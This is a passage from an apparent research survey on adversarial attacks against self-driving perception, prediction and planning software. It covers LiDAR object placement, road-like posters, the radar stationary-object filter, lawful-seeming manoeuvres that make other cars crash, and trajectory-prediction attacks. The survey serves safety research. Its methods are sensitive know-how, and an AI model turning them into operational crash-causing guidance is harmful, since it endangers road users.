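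Zhu and colleagues tested a black-box attack with five added clusters on five segmentation models, using recorded street scenes. Between 62% and 82% of the points on the target vehicles changed to the attacker's chosen label. In a variant that aimed to relabel road as vegetation, the rates were 58% to 78%. Objects at random locations had little effect.

The physical tests used PointNet, which had been the easiest of the five models to fool. The researchers set up three pieces of cardboard near a parked car and drove towards it with a LiDAR on the roof. On average, 97.7% of the car's points lost their "vehicle" label during the approach, and in more than three quarters of the frames the car disappeared completely. It disappeared in 44 of 47 frames beyond 10 metres, but in only 12 of 23 within 10 metres. Two traffic signs and a billboard worked almost as well as the cardboard (95.8%), while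 a second car driving past reduced the rate to 72.3%.

A camera would still have shown the parked car, but a system using both sensors might still have missed it. In a digital test, the researchers also attacked Frustum-PointNet, which first finds a car in the camera image and then looks for its points in the laser scan. The attack did not change the image, but the model missed 87% of the vehicles because the second step failed. The LiDAR detector in Baidu's Apollo driving software missed 77% in the same test. The test covered only ten recorded scenes, and no vehicle in the study drove itself, so the results apply only to individual components. The models all date from 2021 or earlier.

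This attack meets the conditions for a semantics-preserving attack more clearly than most. The objects are real, and a human driver would still see a parked car and stop for it. The cardboard can be ordinary, but its position is computed as carefully as the pattern on an adversarial patch. Ordinary objects can also disrupt motion forecasts or cause a cautious planner to stop the vehicle, though in those cases the perception software may label everything correctly.

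### Posters that look like road

*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, He and colleagues, describes AdvRoad, a poster about the size of a car that is laid on the road. It looks roughly like asphalt, but it makes camera-based detectors report a vehicle that is not there. Because it resembles the road surface, it might seem to belong with natural scenes and ordinary objects that mislead perception.

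The attacker may change only the poster's texture. One network generates textures, and another, trained on more than 2,000 drone photographs of road, penalizes any that do not look like road. Training also rewards the generator when the victim model detects a vehicle at the poster's location. In a second stage, the researchers keep the generator fixed and search its outputs for the texture that works best in a particular scene.

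The tests covered three detectors (BEVDet, BEVDet4D and BEVFormer), each in two versions. On recorded scenes, the poster produced a false vehicle within 2 metres of its centre in 37.3% to 62.6% of attempts, compared with 1.4% to 8.0% for random posters. For the physical test, the researchers trained a detector for their own camera and printed a poster on cheap banner fabric. The attack succeeded in 49.4% of cases in sunlight, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. These are respectable results for a printed attack, but the physical test used only the researchers' own detector, and the designs attacked digitally date from 2021 and 2022.

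AdvRoad is best classed as a disguised patch. Random posters scored low, which shows that the effect depends on the computed texture and not on the presence of a sheet on the road. As with other patches, accurately describing the scene as a road with a road-coloured rectangle on it would not explain the failure. The poster's natural appearance only makes it harder for people to notice.

In one of the paper's comparisons, the researchers trained a generator only to imitate road, with no reward for fooling a detector, and then searched its outputs. The posters they found succeeded 26.7% of the time against one detector. That detector apparently mistakes some ordinary road textures for vehicles, and it might occasionally do the same with real asphalt.

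In a comparison test for AdvRoad, researchers laid a photograph of a real vehicle flat on the road, with no computed pattern, and the detectors reported a vehicle in 6.3% to 45.1% of attempts. Here an accurate description explains the mistake, because the software took a picture of a car for a car. A driver might look twice but would soon see that it was flat.

### Movement that radar discards

In the attacks so far, a learned model makes the error. Radar can lose a real object through a rule that engineers wrote on purpose. It measures speed by the Doppler effect, a change in the frequency of the returning wave:

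f_D = 2v_r / λ

Here f_D is the frequency shift, λ is the wavelength, and v_r is the radial speed, the speed at which the object moves straight towards or away from the radar. The factor of two appears because the wave travels out and back, so an object that comes one metre closer shortens the round trip by two metres. Car radars typically work at around 77 gigahertz, where the wavelength is about 3.9 millimetres, so an object approaching at 10 metres per second shifts the frequency by about 5,100 hertz.

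Movement straight across the radar beam produces no Doppler shift. If an object travels at speed v, at an angle θ to the line pointing away from the radar, its motion contributes v cos θ to the radial speed. At 90 degrees this contribution is zero at any speed.

On a moving car, the radar also has to allow for the car's own speed u. An object at an angle φ from straight ahead closes on the car at

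u cos φ − v cos θ

The term v cos θ is zero for a lamp post, because v is zero, and for a cyclist crossing the beam at right angles, because cos θ is zero. Both cases leave only u cos φ, so at that moment the cyclist has the same Doppler shift as a lamp post in the same place.

Many driver-assistance systems have ignored radar returns that look stationary. Roads are full of fixed metal, such as bridges, sign gantries and drain covers, and radar may be too coarse to show whether a return comes from the lane ahead or from a sign above it. A car that braked for every such return would be unusable, so engineers filtered them out. Unlike most of a vehicle's filters, this one is designed to remove some real objects, and owners' manuals warn that adaptive cruise control may not react to a stopped vehicle.

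An attacker could exploit the filter by changing only how a person or vehicle moves, and could calculate the required motion from the geometry without a search. Keeping the object filtered out is harder than getting it filtered out at first, because the angle changes as the victim drives on, and a tracker may have stored the object's motion from a moment earlier. A vehicle that stops in the lane does not have this difficulty.

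The formula shows that the ambiguity exists but doesn't give a success rate. A camera can see both the cyclist and the stopped car, and finer radar resolution reduces the need to discard stationary returns. Whether a particular car would miss the cyclist or the stopped car depends on its other sensors and on how much its software relies on radar to confirm camera detections.

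## Lawful driving manoeuvres that cause another car to crash

A 2020 video shows a car passing a Tesla on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The Tesla steers off the road, and its driver has to take over. Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the passing driver as perhaps aggressive or inconsiderate, but not obviously malicious. They wanted to know whether someone could cause such failures on purpose while obeying traffic rules.

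The program Acero searches a driving simulator for low-liability manoeuvres. The attacker drives one car near the victim, knows which software the victim runs and can measure its speed and relative position. The attacker tries to make the victim leave its lane or hit something else, such as a third car, a pedestrian or a wall, without damaging the attacker's own car. The attacker works out the manoeuvre in the simulator beforehand, then performs it by hand or programs an automated car to perform it. The Acero study is the clearest so far of semantics-preserving attacks on the road, because it tests complete driving software and defines exactly what the attacker may not do.

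### Rules for the victim and the attacker

Song and colleagues defined failure using seven "missions" for the victim, based on safety standards from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Two require the victim to stay in its lane and keep out of forbidden areas such as pavements. The other five concern collisions and require it to follow the car ahead safely and respond to stationary obstacles, to cars that cut in, to oncoming vehicles that stray into its path, and to pedestrians, cyclists and animals.

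They wrote each mission in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. The car-following mission is

□(TTC(victim, car ahead) > τ)

where □ means "always", TTC is the time to collision and τ is a threshold in seconds. In words, the victim must at every moment be more than τ seconds away from hitting the car ahead, assuming that both cars keep their current speeds. For this mission, τ is a human driver's reaction time plus the time the victim needs to stop under full braking.

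The attacker must satisfy seven constraints. Two are traffic laws: obey signals and signs, including speed limits, and drive on the correct side of the road. Two more limit the controls: the attacker may not brake and accelerate at once, or use more than 60% of the available throttle, brake or steering. This is meant to rule out violent moves such as slamming on the brakes in front of the victim. The other three require the attacker to avoid all collisions, keep a safe distance when following another car, and keep a safe distance when changing lanes.

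The rule about the correct side of the road, for example, is

□(direction(attacker) = direction(road))

which means that the attacker always travels in the direction that the road allows. Without such constraints, the search would settle on the easiest way to cause a crash, which is to ram the victim.

### How the search works

The search needs a number that shows how close the victim is to failing. For collision missions, Song and colleagues use the margin

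margin = TTC − τ

Suppose the victim is 20 metres behind another car and closing at 4 metres per second. It is 5 seconds from a collision, so with a threshold of 3 seconds its margin is 2 seconds. If it were closing at 8 metres per second, it would be 2.5 seconds from a collision. Its margin would be −0.5 seconds, and the mission would have failed even though no crash had happened yet. For the two position missions, the margin is the distance to the area that the victim must not enter.

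Acero builds a manoeuvre one command at a time. It tries a range of small steering, throttle and brake commands for the attacker in the simulator, rewinding the scene after each trial so that every command starts from the same moment. It discards any command that breaks a constraint, keeps the one that most lowers the victim's margin, and repeats the process from the new position. In later rounds it concentrates on commands that move the attacker, relative to the victim, in the direction that has already lowered the margin. The search ends when the margin reaches zero. If Acero uses up its allowance of commands first, it starts again from different positions and speeds.

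Rewinding is difficult because some driving software stores earlier camera frames. If the simulator only moved the cars back a step, the victim's software would still hold frames from the step that was undone. Acero therefore restarts the scene and replays all the earlier commands, which is slow but keeps the victim's memory consistent.

### What the search found

Song and colleagues tested two open-source systems in the CARLA simulator. Openpilot (version 0.8.6) is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while a human supervises, and in these tests it used only a camera. Autoware (version 1.14.0) is designed to drive without supervision under certain conditions and used LiDAR, cameras and radar. For each mission, the researchers ran 500 cases with only the traffic the mission required and 500 with extra traffic and varied weather, for a total of 7,000 cases.

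The victim failed in 341 cases (4.87%), 219 with openpilot and 122 with Autoware. It hit something in 73.3% of these failures. The table adds up the two sets of 500 cases for each mission.

| Mission | Software | Failures in 1,000 cases | Failures that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | openpilot | 101 | 10 |
| Follow the car ahead safely | openpilot | 118 | 118 |
| Keep out of forbidden areas | Autoware | 0 | 0 |
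| Respond to stationary obstacles | Autoware | 14 | 14 |
| Respond to cut-ins | Autoware | 57 | 57 |
| Respond to oncoming vehicles | Autoware | 22 | 22 |
| Respond to pedestrians, cyclists and other moving objects | Autoware | 29 | 29 |

In all 91 failures without a collision, openpilot left its lane. Every Autoware failure was a collision. Autoware never entered a forbidden area because it plans its route before departure and does not change it on the way, so the attacker could not divert it.

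Extra traffic reduced total failures from 179 to 162 because other cars left the attacker less room. But failures of the car-following mission nearly doubled, from 40 to 78.

Many of the 341 failures were variations on the same manoeuvre. Song and colleagues grouped them by the similarity of the attacker's path and counted 28 distinct manoeuvres, 13 against openpilot and 15 against Autoware. The count depends on the similarity threshold, which they set separately for each mission.

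The simulated cars lacked automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes when it detects an imminent collision, because the available simulators did not support it. Song and colleagues accept that the system might have prevented some of the crashes. They point out, however, that manufacturers mainly test it on collisions straight ahead, that it often misses pedestrians and cyclists, and that sudden braking can cause a crash with the car behind.

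It is unclear how much the guided search helped. Song and colleagues also ran 700 cases without guidance, in which the attacker obeyed the constraints but had no information about the victim's margin. They report a success rate of 1.4% for these cases but also give the result as 16 of 700, which is 2.3%. Depending on which figure is correct, guidance raised the success rate by a factor of about 3.5 or 2.1. Constructing a manoeuvre took about four minutes with guidance and four seconds without it. On openpilot, where setting up a scene took about eight seconds, someone could run roughly 20 unguided attempts in the time of one guided attempt. By these figures, trial and error might well find more openpilot failures per hour.

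### Why the cars crashed

Four of the researchers reviewed the driving logs by hand and assigned each of the 28 manoeuvres to one of three causes: blocked vision (13), perception errors (10) and planning errors (5).

In the blocked-vision cases, the victim detected an obstacle only about a second before the crash, or not at all. In one, the attacker brakes moderately in front of an openpilot car, then speeds up and turns right. The attacker's car has briefly hidden the bend from openpilot's camera, and openpilot drives straight on, over the pavement and into a concrete wall. Song and colleagues explain that openpilot uses only a short history of camera frames, and argue that a human driver would have remembered seeing the bend and slowed down when the other car blocked the view.

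That argument is plausible for a bend that was visible beforehand. It is weaker when a truck hid a pedestrian all along, because a human could not have seen the pedestrian either. With only the required traffic present, all 17 of Autoware's collisions with pedestrians and cyclists happened when the attacker drove a truck. Song and colleagues did not test human drivers in these scenes. Some of the 13 manoeuvres may therefore fail the condition that the task stays the same for a competent human, or the condition that safe success remains possible. Extra side cameras would help in many of the cases, because one car cannot easily block several viewpoints at once.

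A manoeuvre is classed as causing a perception error if the victim's sensors had a clear view but its software misclassified an object, lost track of it or forecast its path wrongly. This category is broader than the usual meaning of perception because it includes prediction. In the best-documented example, which is a prediction error, an Autoware car approaches a crossroads where a police car is stopped directly ahead. The attacker, slightly in front and to the left, begins to move across as if to cut in, then breaks off, passes the police car and steers away. The Autoware car drives into the police car.

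The logs showed that Autoware had detected both cars correctly. When the attacker began to cut in, the prediction module reasonably forecast that the attacker would turn right. But as the attacker passed the police car, the module transferred this forecast to the police car. Autoware therefore predicted that the stationary police car would turn out of the way, and did not brake. When Song and colleagues ran the scene without the attacker, Autoware stopped, which makes the case unusually convincing. The police car was in plain view throughout, a human driver would not have expected it to turn because of what the other car did, and Autoware could still have stopped in time.

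Acero found this failure by watching how the complete system behaved. Other researchers compute misleading movements directly against a prediction model.

All five planning errors occurred in Autoware. The sensors had a clear view and the perception output was correct, but the planner chose a path that led to a crash. Three of the five errors came from badly set parameters. In one, a parameter that controls braking for obstacles defaulted to zero, so the planner skipped the step that would have slowed the car. After the researchers changed that value, the same manoeuvre no longer caused a crash. This error was an ordinary configuration bug and isn't evidence of a general weakness in autonomous driving.

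### Repeating a manoeuvre

An attacker on a real road cannot go back and retry a manoeuvre. To test how well the manoeuvres would work a second time, Song and colleagues replayed the exact commands from one example in each of the 28 groups in 14 kinds of simulated weather. On average, the openpilot attacks worked in 36.8% of the weather settings and the Autoware attacks in 22.9%. Four of the Autoware attacks failed in all 14. Rain and low sun reduced the success rate slightly, partly because the attacker's own car crashed more often.

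In one attack on openpilot, the attacker cuts in where sunlight reflects off a wet motorway. The glare hides the attacker's car from the camera until the two cars are very close, and openpilot swerves into the barrier. The attack worked only on a wet road with the sun overhead, and failed when the sun was behind the victim's car. Glare can also blind people, so a human driver might have had trouble there too.

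In another test, the researchers randomly changed each command by up to 5% to imitate imperfect driving. The attacks then succeeded 25.4% of the time against openpilot and 26.7% against Autoware. Song and colleagues conclude that a human driver could still carry them out. The result can equally be read as a weakness of the attack, because about three in four attempts failed, and many people would struggle to keep their errors within 5%. On a real road, the weather, the surrounding traffic and the driver's errors would all vary at once.

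If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries. The replays followed a fixed script, so a driver who adjusted to the victim's reactions might do better, but nobody has measured by how much.

### How low is the liability?

Acero enforces only two traffic laws. Song and colleagues chose them because they are consistent across countries and because breaking them is a major cause of crashes. A real traffic code also covers signalling, lane changes near junctions, obstruction and careless driving. The feint beside the police car takes place at a crossroads and could easily break one of these rules.

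The constraints on safe distance are also looser than they sound, because they rely on time to collision, which is infinite when two cars travel at the same speed, even if they are only a metre apart. An attacker who matched the victim's speed could therefore move into a tiny gap and still satisfy these constraints, though police would probably consider it dangerous driving.

Researchers could write stricter constraints. *LawBreaker* (2022) translates traffic laws into formulas in much greater detail and distinguishes 82 possible violations. It checks whether the driving software under test breaks the law, but similar formulas could restrict an attacker. Some of Acero's 28 manoeuvres would probably fail such a check. Song and colleagues say that users can add local traffic rules, but they did not test how many attacks would remain.

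Some of the manoeuvres also probably do not look innocent. Song and colleagues write that they all would to an outside observer, but they attribute the perception errors partly to the attacker's erratic driving and suggest training trackers to handle abrupt movements. They did not show the manoeuvres to police officers, insurers or ordinary drivers, so their claim is based on the seven formulas.

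A lawful-looking manoeuvre can still be an offence if the driver intends harm. Changing lanes is legal, but doing so to make another car hit a pedestrian can amount to assault or homicide in many legal systems, even if the driver signals and stays below the speed limit. The constraints on the attacker's driving make intent harder to prove without making the act lawful. Song and colleagues come close to saying this when they warn that an attacker who drops the constraints would find it harder to deny malicious intent.

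The low success rate of the replays also makes the attack harder to deny, because an attacker who needs several attempts may appear repeatedly in the victim's recordings. A file of simulated attacks on the attacker's computer would also be hard to explain.

### AV-Fuzzer and the question of fault

The search for harmful manoeuvres began as software testing. Fuzzing is a common way to find bugs, in which one program feeds huge numbers of varied inputs to another until the second program fails. *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) applied fuzzing to traffic by varying how nearby cars accelerate, brake and change lanes, and tested version 3.5 of Baidu's Apollo software in simulation.

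Their measure of danger is

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance the tested car can travel before it hits something and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A negative δ means that the car needs more room than it has. Unlike time to collision, this measure treats a car that follows too closely as unsafe even when both cars travel at the same speed.

AV-Fuzzer uses a genetic algorithm that starts with a set of random traffic scenes, favours those with the lowest δ, and combines and alters them to produce the next set. When a scene comes close to a crash, the program searches small variations of it more intensively. If the search stops improving, the program starts again with scenes unlike any it has tried. In 20 hours it found 13 crashes, compared with 5 for a method based on reinforcement learning and 1 for random variation. After 200 hours it had found 59, all belonging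 to five types that had already appeared in the first 20 hours.

Several of these types resemble Acero's results. In one, a car drifts slowly into Apollo's lane, and Apollo either fails to forecast the movement or forecasts it correctly and tries to overtake anyway. In one case of this type, Apollo estimated the other car's speed as zero when it was moving at 4.56 metres per second. In another type, Apollo mistakes two side-by-side cars for a single car in the next lane and accelerates into the one ahead of it. In a third, Apollo plans a long curve around two slow cars and keeps to the plan after they speed up, so it travels between two lanes until it hits one of the cars.

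Li and colleagues had some evidence that such failures occur outside the simulator. In Fremont, California, a Tesla overtook a Pony.ai test car and merged into its lane, and the test car hit it from behind. The crash looks much like one type that AV-Fuzzer found, in which Apollo does not anticipate that an overtaking car will cut in. Li and colleagues present the Fremont crash as an accident, not an attack.

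The cars that AV-Fuzzer controls may break traffic laws and be involved in the crash, so it does not search for low-liability manoeuvres. When Song and colleagues switched off Acero's constraints, it found similar crashes between the attacker and the victim. They judged that AV-Fuzzer could have found only 7 of Acero's 28 manoeuvres, because the other 21 needed missions that AV-Fuzzer does not cover or finer control, such as steering within a lane.

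Li and colleagues claim that Apollo was at fault in every crash they report. In one type, however, a car overtakes Apollo, cuts in close ahead and slows down, and Apollo cannot brake in time. In another, the car ahead hits a stationary vehicle and stops suddenly. Apollo begins to brake 7.3 metres away but needs at least 8.75 metres to stop, so δ is about −1.5 metres. Li and colleagues suggest that Apollo could have steered into the next lane if it was free, but a human in the same position might have crashed too.

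Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *DynNPC*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about this kind of test. They describe a similar scene, in which a car cuts in abruptly at short range and the tested car brakes but cannot stop in time, and they blame the car that cut in. They also cite a study in which 240 hours of automated testing produced 1,109 violations, and people who examined them by hand attributed every one to the other vehicles. A large number of simulated crashes may therefore reveal little about the tested car.

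Their own method decides what the other cars do during the simulation. These cars must obey traffic lights, respect solid lines and speed limits, and brake or change lanes only if they leave the tested car enough room. They may still drive assertively, such as by speeding up to overtake. Here the rules make any remaining crash informative about the tested car, whereas in Acero they protect the attacker. The rules here also come closer to guaranteeing that safe success remains possible.

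### Newer driving software

The early studies tested versions of openpilot, Autoware and Apollo that are now out of date. Lu and colleagues tested Apollo 8.0 and still found failures they attributed to Apollo. Their method raised the share of violations caused by Apollo by an average of 125% compared with four earlier methods, including AV-Fuzzer, and found at least 40% more distinct kinds of these violations. These figures compare testing methods, so they don't show how often Apollo 8.0 would crash in traffic or whether it is safer than version 3.5.

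Other test programs also reportedly found more failures than AV-Fuzzer. *DriveFuzz* (2022) reproduced all five of AV-Fuzzer's crash types and found 34 bugs, 26 of which AV-Fuzzer would have missed, partly because it looks only for collisions between vehicles. *SimADFuzz* (2024) focuses on altering the behaviour of cars near the tested one and found 32 more violations than AV-Fuzzer. Only four of its findings were collisions by InterFuser, the driving model it tested. The rest included milder failures such as straying into another lane, so the total is a poor measure of physical danger.

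Openpilot appears to have improved. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) found that a later version kept a larger distance from the car ahead and avoided accidents in most scenarios, including cut-ins. But even without an attack, that version crashed when the car ahead braked abruptly on a curve. An attacker could stage that scene without a search, although abrupt braking might exceed Acero's limit on the controls.

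Simpler automation such as adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead, can also be vulnerable. *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) simulated three cars with this system following an attacker on a straight road, with no room to change lanes. The attacker could only accelerate and brake, and had to make the followers collide with one another without colliding with them itself. A search found many ways to do this, generally by opening a gap and then braking hard so that the disturbance passed down the line. In the worst crash from the simpler attack patterns, the two cars' speeds differed by 25 kilometres per hour.

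The attacker may brake as hard as the car allows, and the search does not check traffic laws, so these are not low-liability manoeuvres. The followers also drove very close together. The largest gap tested was 15 metres at 72 to 108 kilometres per hour, which is at most three quarters of a second of travel, while drivers commonly learn to keep about two seconds. In the simpler attacks, a gap of 14 metres or more prevented every collision. When the attacker could freely choose the pattern of braking and acceleration, success was lowest at gaps of 11 metres or more but rose again at higher speeds. Cruise control that keeps a normal distance might resist the attack entirely, though the study did not test this.

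Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues argue that such an attack differs from harassing a human driver in two ways. An attacker who finds a manoeuvre that works can repeat it against many cars with the same software and expect the same result. The attacker can also be more confident of escaping unhurt, since a human driver might react unpredictably and hit the attacker's car. Acero's replays only partly support the first point. Identical software does allow the attack to be reused on other cars, but a small change in the weather or in the attacker's driving usually made it fail.

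An attack can use lawful driving and still not be semantics-preserving. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacking car stops at red lights and drives normally, but a screen on its back shows patterns computed to steer the car behind. When the attacker stops at a light, it switches the screen off, and the victim drives normally again. The effect depends on the patterns, so this is a patch attack in which the car's movements mainly keep the screen in view.

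All the Acero, AV-Fuzzer and D4+ crashes happened in simulators, and simulated crashes cannot always be reproduced on real roads. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that could narrow that gap. It connects simulated traffic to physical vehicles, generates threatening behaviour by other cars, and supports Apollo, openpilot and five commercial vehicles, including Teslas and a Xiaomi. The description includes no attack results, so it does not show whether a production car would fail.

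## Movements that mislead predictions of intent

A prediction module forecasts what other vehicles will do from a few seconds of tracked positions. The same movement can have different explanations. A car drifting towards a lane marking may be about to change lanes, or its driver may have reached for a drink. An attacker can therefore drive in a way that causes a wrong prediction. In one of Acero's simulated crashes, the attacker's car caused the victim vehicle to predict that a stationary police car would turn. Researchers have also attacked forecasting models directly, by computing the movement that maximizes the forecast's error.

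### How a small drift grows

Version 6.0 of Baidu's Apollo software forecasts from two seconds of positions, sampled ten times a second. Models trained on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving, typically take in two seconds and forecast six. The simplest forecast assumes that a car will keep its current velocity. If p(0) is the car's position now and p(−Δ) its position Δ seconds ago, the forecast for T seconds ahead is

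p̂(T) = p(0) + T × (p(0) − p(−Δ)) / Δ

Suppose a car in the middle of its lane drifts 0.3 metres to the left in one second. A forecast that extends this drift for three more seconds puts the car 1.2 metres left of the middle. A car 1.7 metres wide in a lane 3.7 metres wide has one metre to spare on each side when centred, so the forecast puts its left side 0.2 metres into the next lane, even if the driver has already straightened up.

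In general, a sideways shift of δ metres over the last Δ seconds moves the forecast for T seconds ahead by δ(1 + T/Δ). This is four times the shift in this example, and would be seven times if the shift had happened within half a second. Forecasts that also extrapolate the car's acceleration can be even more sensitive, because an error in acceleration causes a position error that grows with the square of the time.

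Neural networks replace this formula with patterns learned from recorded traffic, which relate a car's past positions, its neighbours' movements and sometimes the map to where the car went next. Many produce several possible paths with probabilities. But they still have to estimate speed and direction from small differences between positions, so a small change to those positions can greatly change the predicted path.

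The survey of sensor attacks by Zhang, Luo and colleagues describes how prediction can turn a position error at medium range into an apparent conflict close to the autonomous car. It concludes that an attacker can mislead prediction only with an error that persists from frame to frame. According to the survey, existing methods of forging laser returns can produce such an error. An attacker who uses a real car does not need to forge returns, because the car is present in every frame.

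### Searching for a misleading path

Let X be the attacking car's recorded past, Y its recorded future and F the forecasting model. The attacker looks for a change δ to the past that solves

maximize E(F(X + δ), Y)

subject to two conditions: a real car can drive X + δ, and X + δ still looks like normal driving. E measures the forecast error, usually as the average distance between the forecast positions and the real ones. An attacker may care more about its direction. An error to the left can suggest a lane change, and an error to the rear can suggest braking.

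In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) kept the car's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the average in recorded traffic. They also kept every position within one metre of the original, so that a car driving in the middle of its lane would stay in it. Whenever a candidate trajectory broke a limit, their program scaled down the whole change until the trajectory met the limits.

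Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested three models on three collections of recorded traffic. The white-box attack raised the average forecast error by 167%. The error averaged 2.03 metres in the sideways attacks and 3.84 metres in the forward and backward ones. In 62.2% of attacks, the error exceeded half a lane's width, which the researchers consider large enough to change the victim's decisions.

Hiding the model's internals did little to protect it. A black-box search that could only query the model did about as well as the white-box one, and paths computed against one model usually raised the error of another. *DTP-Attack* (2026) proposes a black-box method that uses the outcome of each attempt instead of a numerical score. None of these attacks tampers with the model's training, unlike backdoor attacks triggered by a particular driving behaviour.

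On one of the three datasets, cutting the allowed shift from 1 metre to 0.2 metres reduced the increase in error from 239% to 86%. When the attack had to keep the forecast wrong for three seconds rather than a moment, the share of errors larger than half a lane fell from 53.6% to 22%. A planner that updates its forecast several times a second may recover from one bad frame, so the sustained attack better indicates what would happen on a road.

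In the clearest example, the attacking car drives alongside the victim and stays within half a metre of its own original path. The average leftward error in its predicted path rises from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, and it appears to be moving into the victim's lane. Under Apollo's planning rules, the victim would then brake at 12 metres per second squared, harder than ordinary tyres usually allow. Zhang, Hu and colleagues calculated this figure and did not measure it on a car. However, they reproduced a fake lane change against the complete Apollo 6.0 software in a simulator, where it made the victim brake.

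The fake lane change is an attack of the first grade because the victim should have driven on. The same method can hide a real lane change, which is an attack of the second grade. In one case, the attacking car moved into the victim's lane while the forecast still showed it going straight, and the victim detected the lane change 2.5 seconds late.

The attacking car changes its acceleration unusually often, however. A simple test for this caught 88% of the attacks but also flagged 27% of ordinary paths. Following such a path by hand would also be difficult, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that the attacker could let software drive.

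### Paths that a car can drive

A path can look harmless and still be impossible to drive. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) argue that limits taken from recorded traffic are too loose because, in recordings with only two positions a second, small position errors become large acceleration errors. They note that the highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can manage. This example is a little unfair to Zhang, Hu and colleagues, whose limit for nuScenes was only 2.55 metres per second squared in the direction of travel. The better evidence is that 9% to 14% of the paths from their method required turns too tight for a car.

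AdvDO changes what a driver controls instead of moving the positions directly. In its model of a vehicle, v is the speed, θ the heading, a the acceleration and κ the curvature, which measures how sharply the path bends:

v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t)Δt

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t)κ(t)Δt

The position follows from the speed and heading, so the car can move sideways only by steering while it moves forward. AdvDO first fills the gaps between the recorded positions with a path a car could have driven. It then adjusts the acceleration a and curvature κ step by step to increase the forecast error, with penalties for coming close to other cars, straying about a metre from the original path or exceeding the vehicle's limits.

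Cao and colleagues tested the models AgentFormer and Trajectron++ on 150 nuScenes scenes. They report that errors rose by more than 50% on general measures and 37% on planning-aware ones, which give more weight to errors that would affect the victim's own plan. The average error for the version of AgentFormer that also uses a map rose from 1.83 to 3.39 metres.

They also reran the attack by Zhang, Hu and colleagues with realistic limits, and the same model's error rose only from 1.83 to 1.88 metres. This casts doubt on the large effects reported earlier, although the rerun allowed 30 search steps and the original allowed up to 100.

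The attacking paths apparently looked lawful. Five licensed drivers judged 50 of them and, on average, thought only 2.2 broke the rules.

To test whether the wrong forecasts would cause crashes, Cao and colleagues connected the model to two planners in simulation. One follows the middle of the lane by fixed rules, and the other, which uses model predictive control (MPC), chooses more freely among possible paths.

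| Planner | Updates its plan? | Collisions in 150 scenes | Left the road in 150 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | No | 26 | – |
| MPC | No | 10 | 43 |
| Rule-based | Every half-second | 12 | – |
| MPC | Every half-second | 7 | 23 |

The rule-based planner cannot leave the road by design, but it also cannot swerve around an oncoming car. The rows with updates are more realistic and contain about half as many failures. Even these counts may be too high, because the other cars only replayed their recorded movements. In one published example, the victim stops for no good reason and the car behind hits it, though a real driver might have braked.

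As a defence, Cao and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked examples along with the correct answers. They measured its effect partly by the miss rate, the share of forecasts that stray too far from the real path. The training lowered AgentFormer's miss rate under attack from 44.0% to 36.4%, but raised it on ordinary traffic from 28.2% to 35.1%. The increase is almost as large as the reduction, so the defence does more harm than good if attacks are rare. Training on the less realistic paths from the earlier method led to an even higher miss rate on ordinary traffic, 37.8%.

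Realistic paths may be more useful as extra training data. When Cao and colleagues trained AgentFormer with paths generated to add variety rather than to fool it, its average error on ordinary traffic fell from 1.83 to 1.69 metres.

### When the recorded future no longer fits

Both attacks measure the error against the attacking car's recorded future, but they change the car's past, so it may no longer be able to reach that future. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) give the example of a driver who wants to turn left while making an oncoming driverless car predict otherwise. The search edits the driver's approach until the model forecasts no left turn. But the edited approach may make the turn physically impossible, in which case the forecast is correct and the search wrongly counts it as an error.

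The earlier methods partly addressed this problem. Zhang, Hu and colleagues included three recorded positions on either side of the changed stretch when they checked the car's movement, so that the join would look natural. One version of AdvDO changes the car's past movement but keeps its current state fixed, so the recorded future should still be reachable from the same position and speed. That version raised AgentFormer's error from 1.83 to 2.23 metres, while the version that lets the current state change raised it to 3.39 metres. Much of the larger increase may therefore come from cars that really were heading somewhere else.

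Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues change a car's future path as well as its past path, and require both to stay close to the original manoeuvre. Like AdvDO, their method adjusts acceleration and curvature, so a car can drive the whole path. They tested Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns by 16 people in a driving simulator, with forecasts of 1.2 seconds. The table compares four attacks designed to maximise the average error.

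| What the attack changes | Average forecast error | Average acceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Past positions | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Past positions, with limits from recorded traffic | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Past acceleration and curvature | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Past and future acceleration and curvature | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² |

The attacks on positions need about five times the acceleration of gravity, so no driver could perform them. The fully constrained attack is drivable and still doubles the error, but the increase is only 13.5 centimetres. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison disadvantages the method with limits from recorded traffic, because the simulator data include several collisions, which made the limits very loose.

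Another proposed attack is more dangerous because the car really is about to hit the victim while the forecast still looks safe. Around 72% of the resulting paths led to a collision, and the model hardly ever predicted one. But the attack changed the car's past positions by at most 7 centimetres on average, so there was almost nothing for the model to detect. The driver approaches normally and then takes a different path, and with at most 1.2 seconds left, a human might not react in time either. The attacker also crashes into the victim, so the manoeuvre is not low-liability, and it may leave no safe way out. The result reflects the limits of forecasting from positions more than a weakness in this model.

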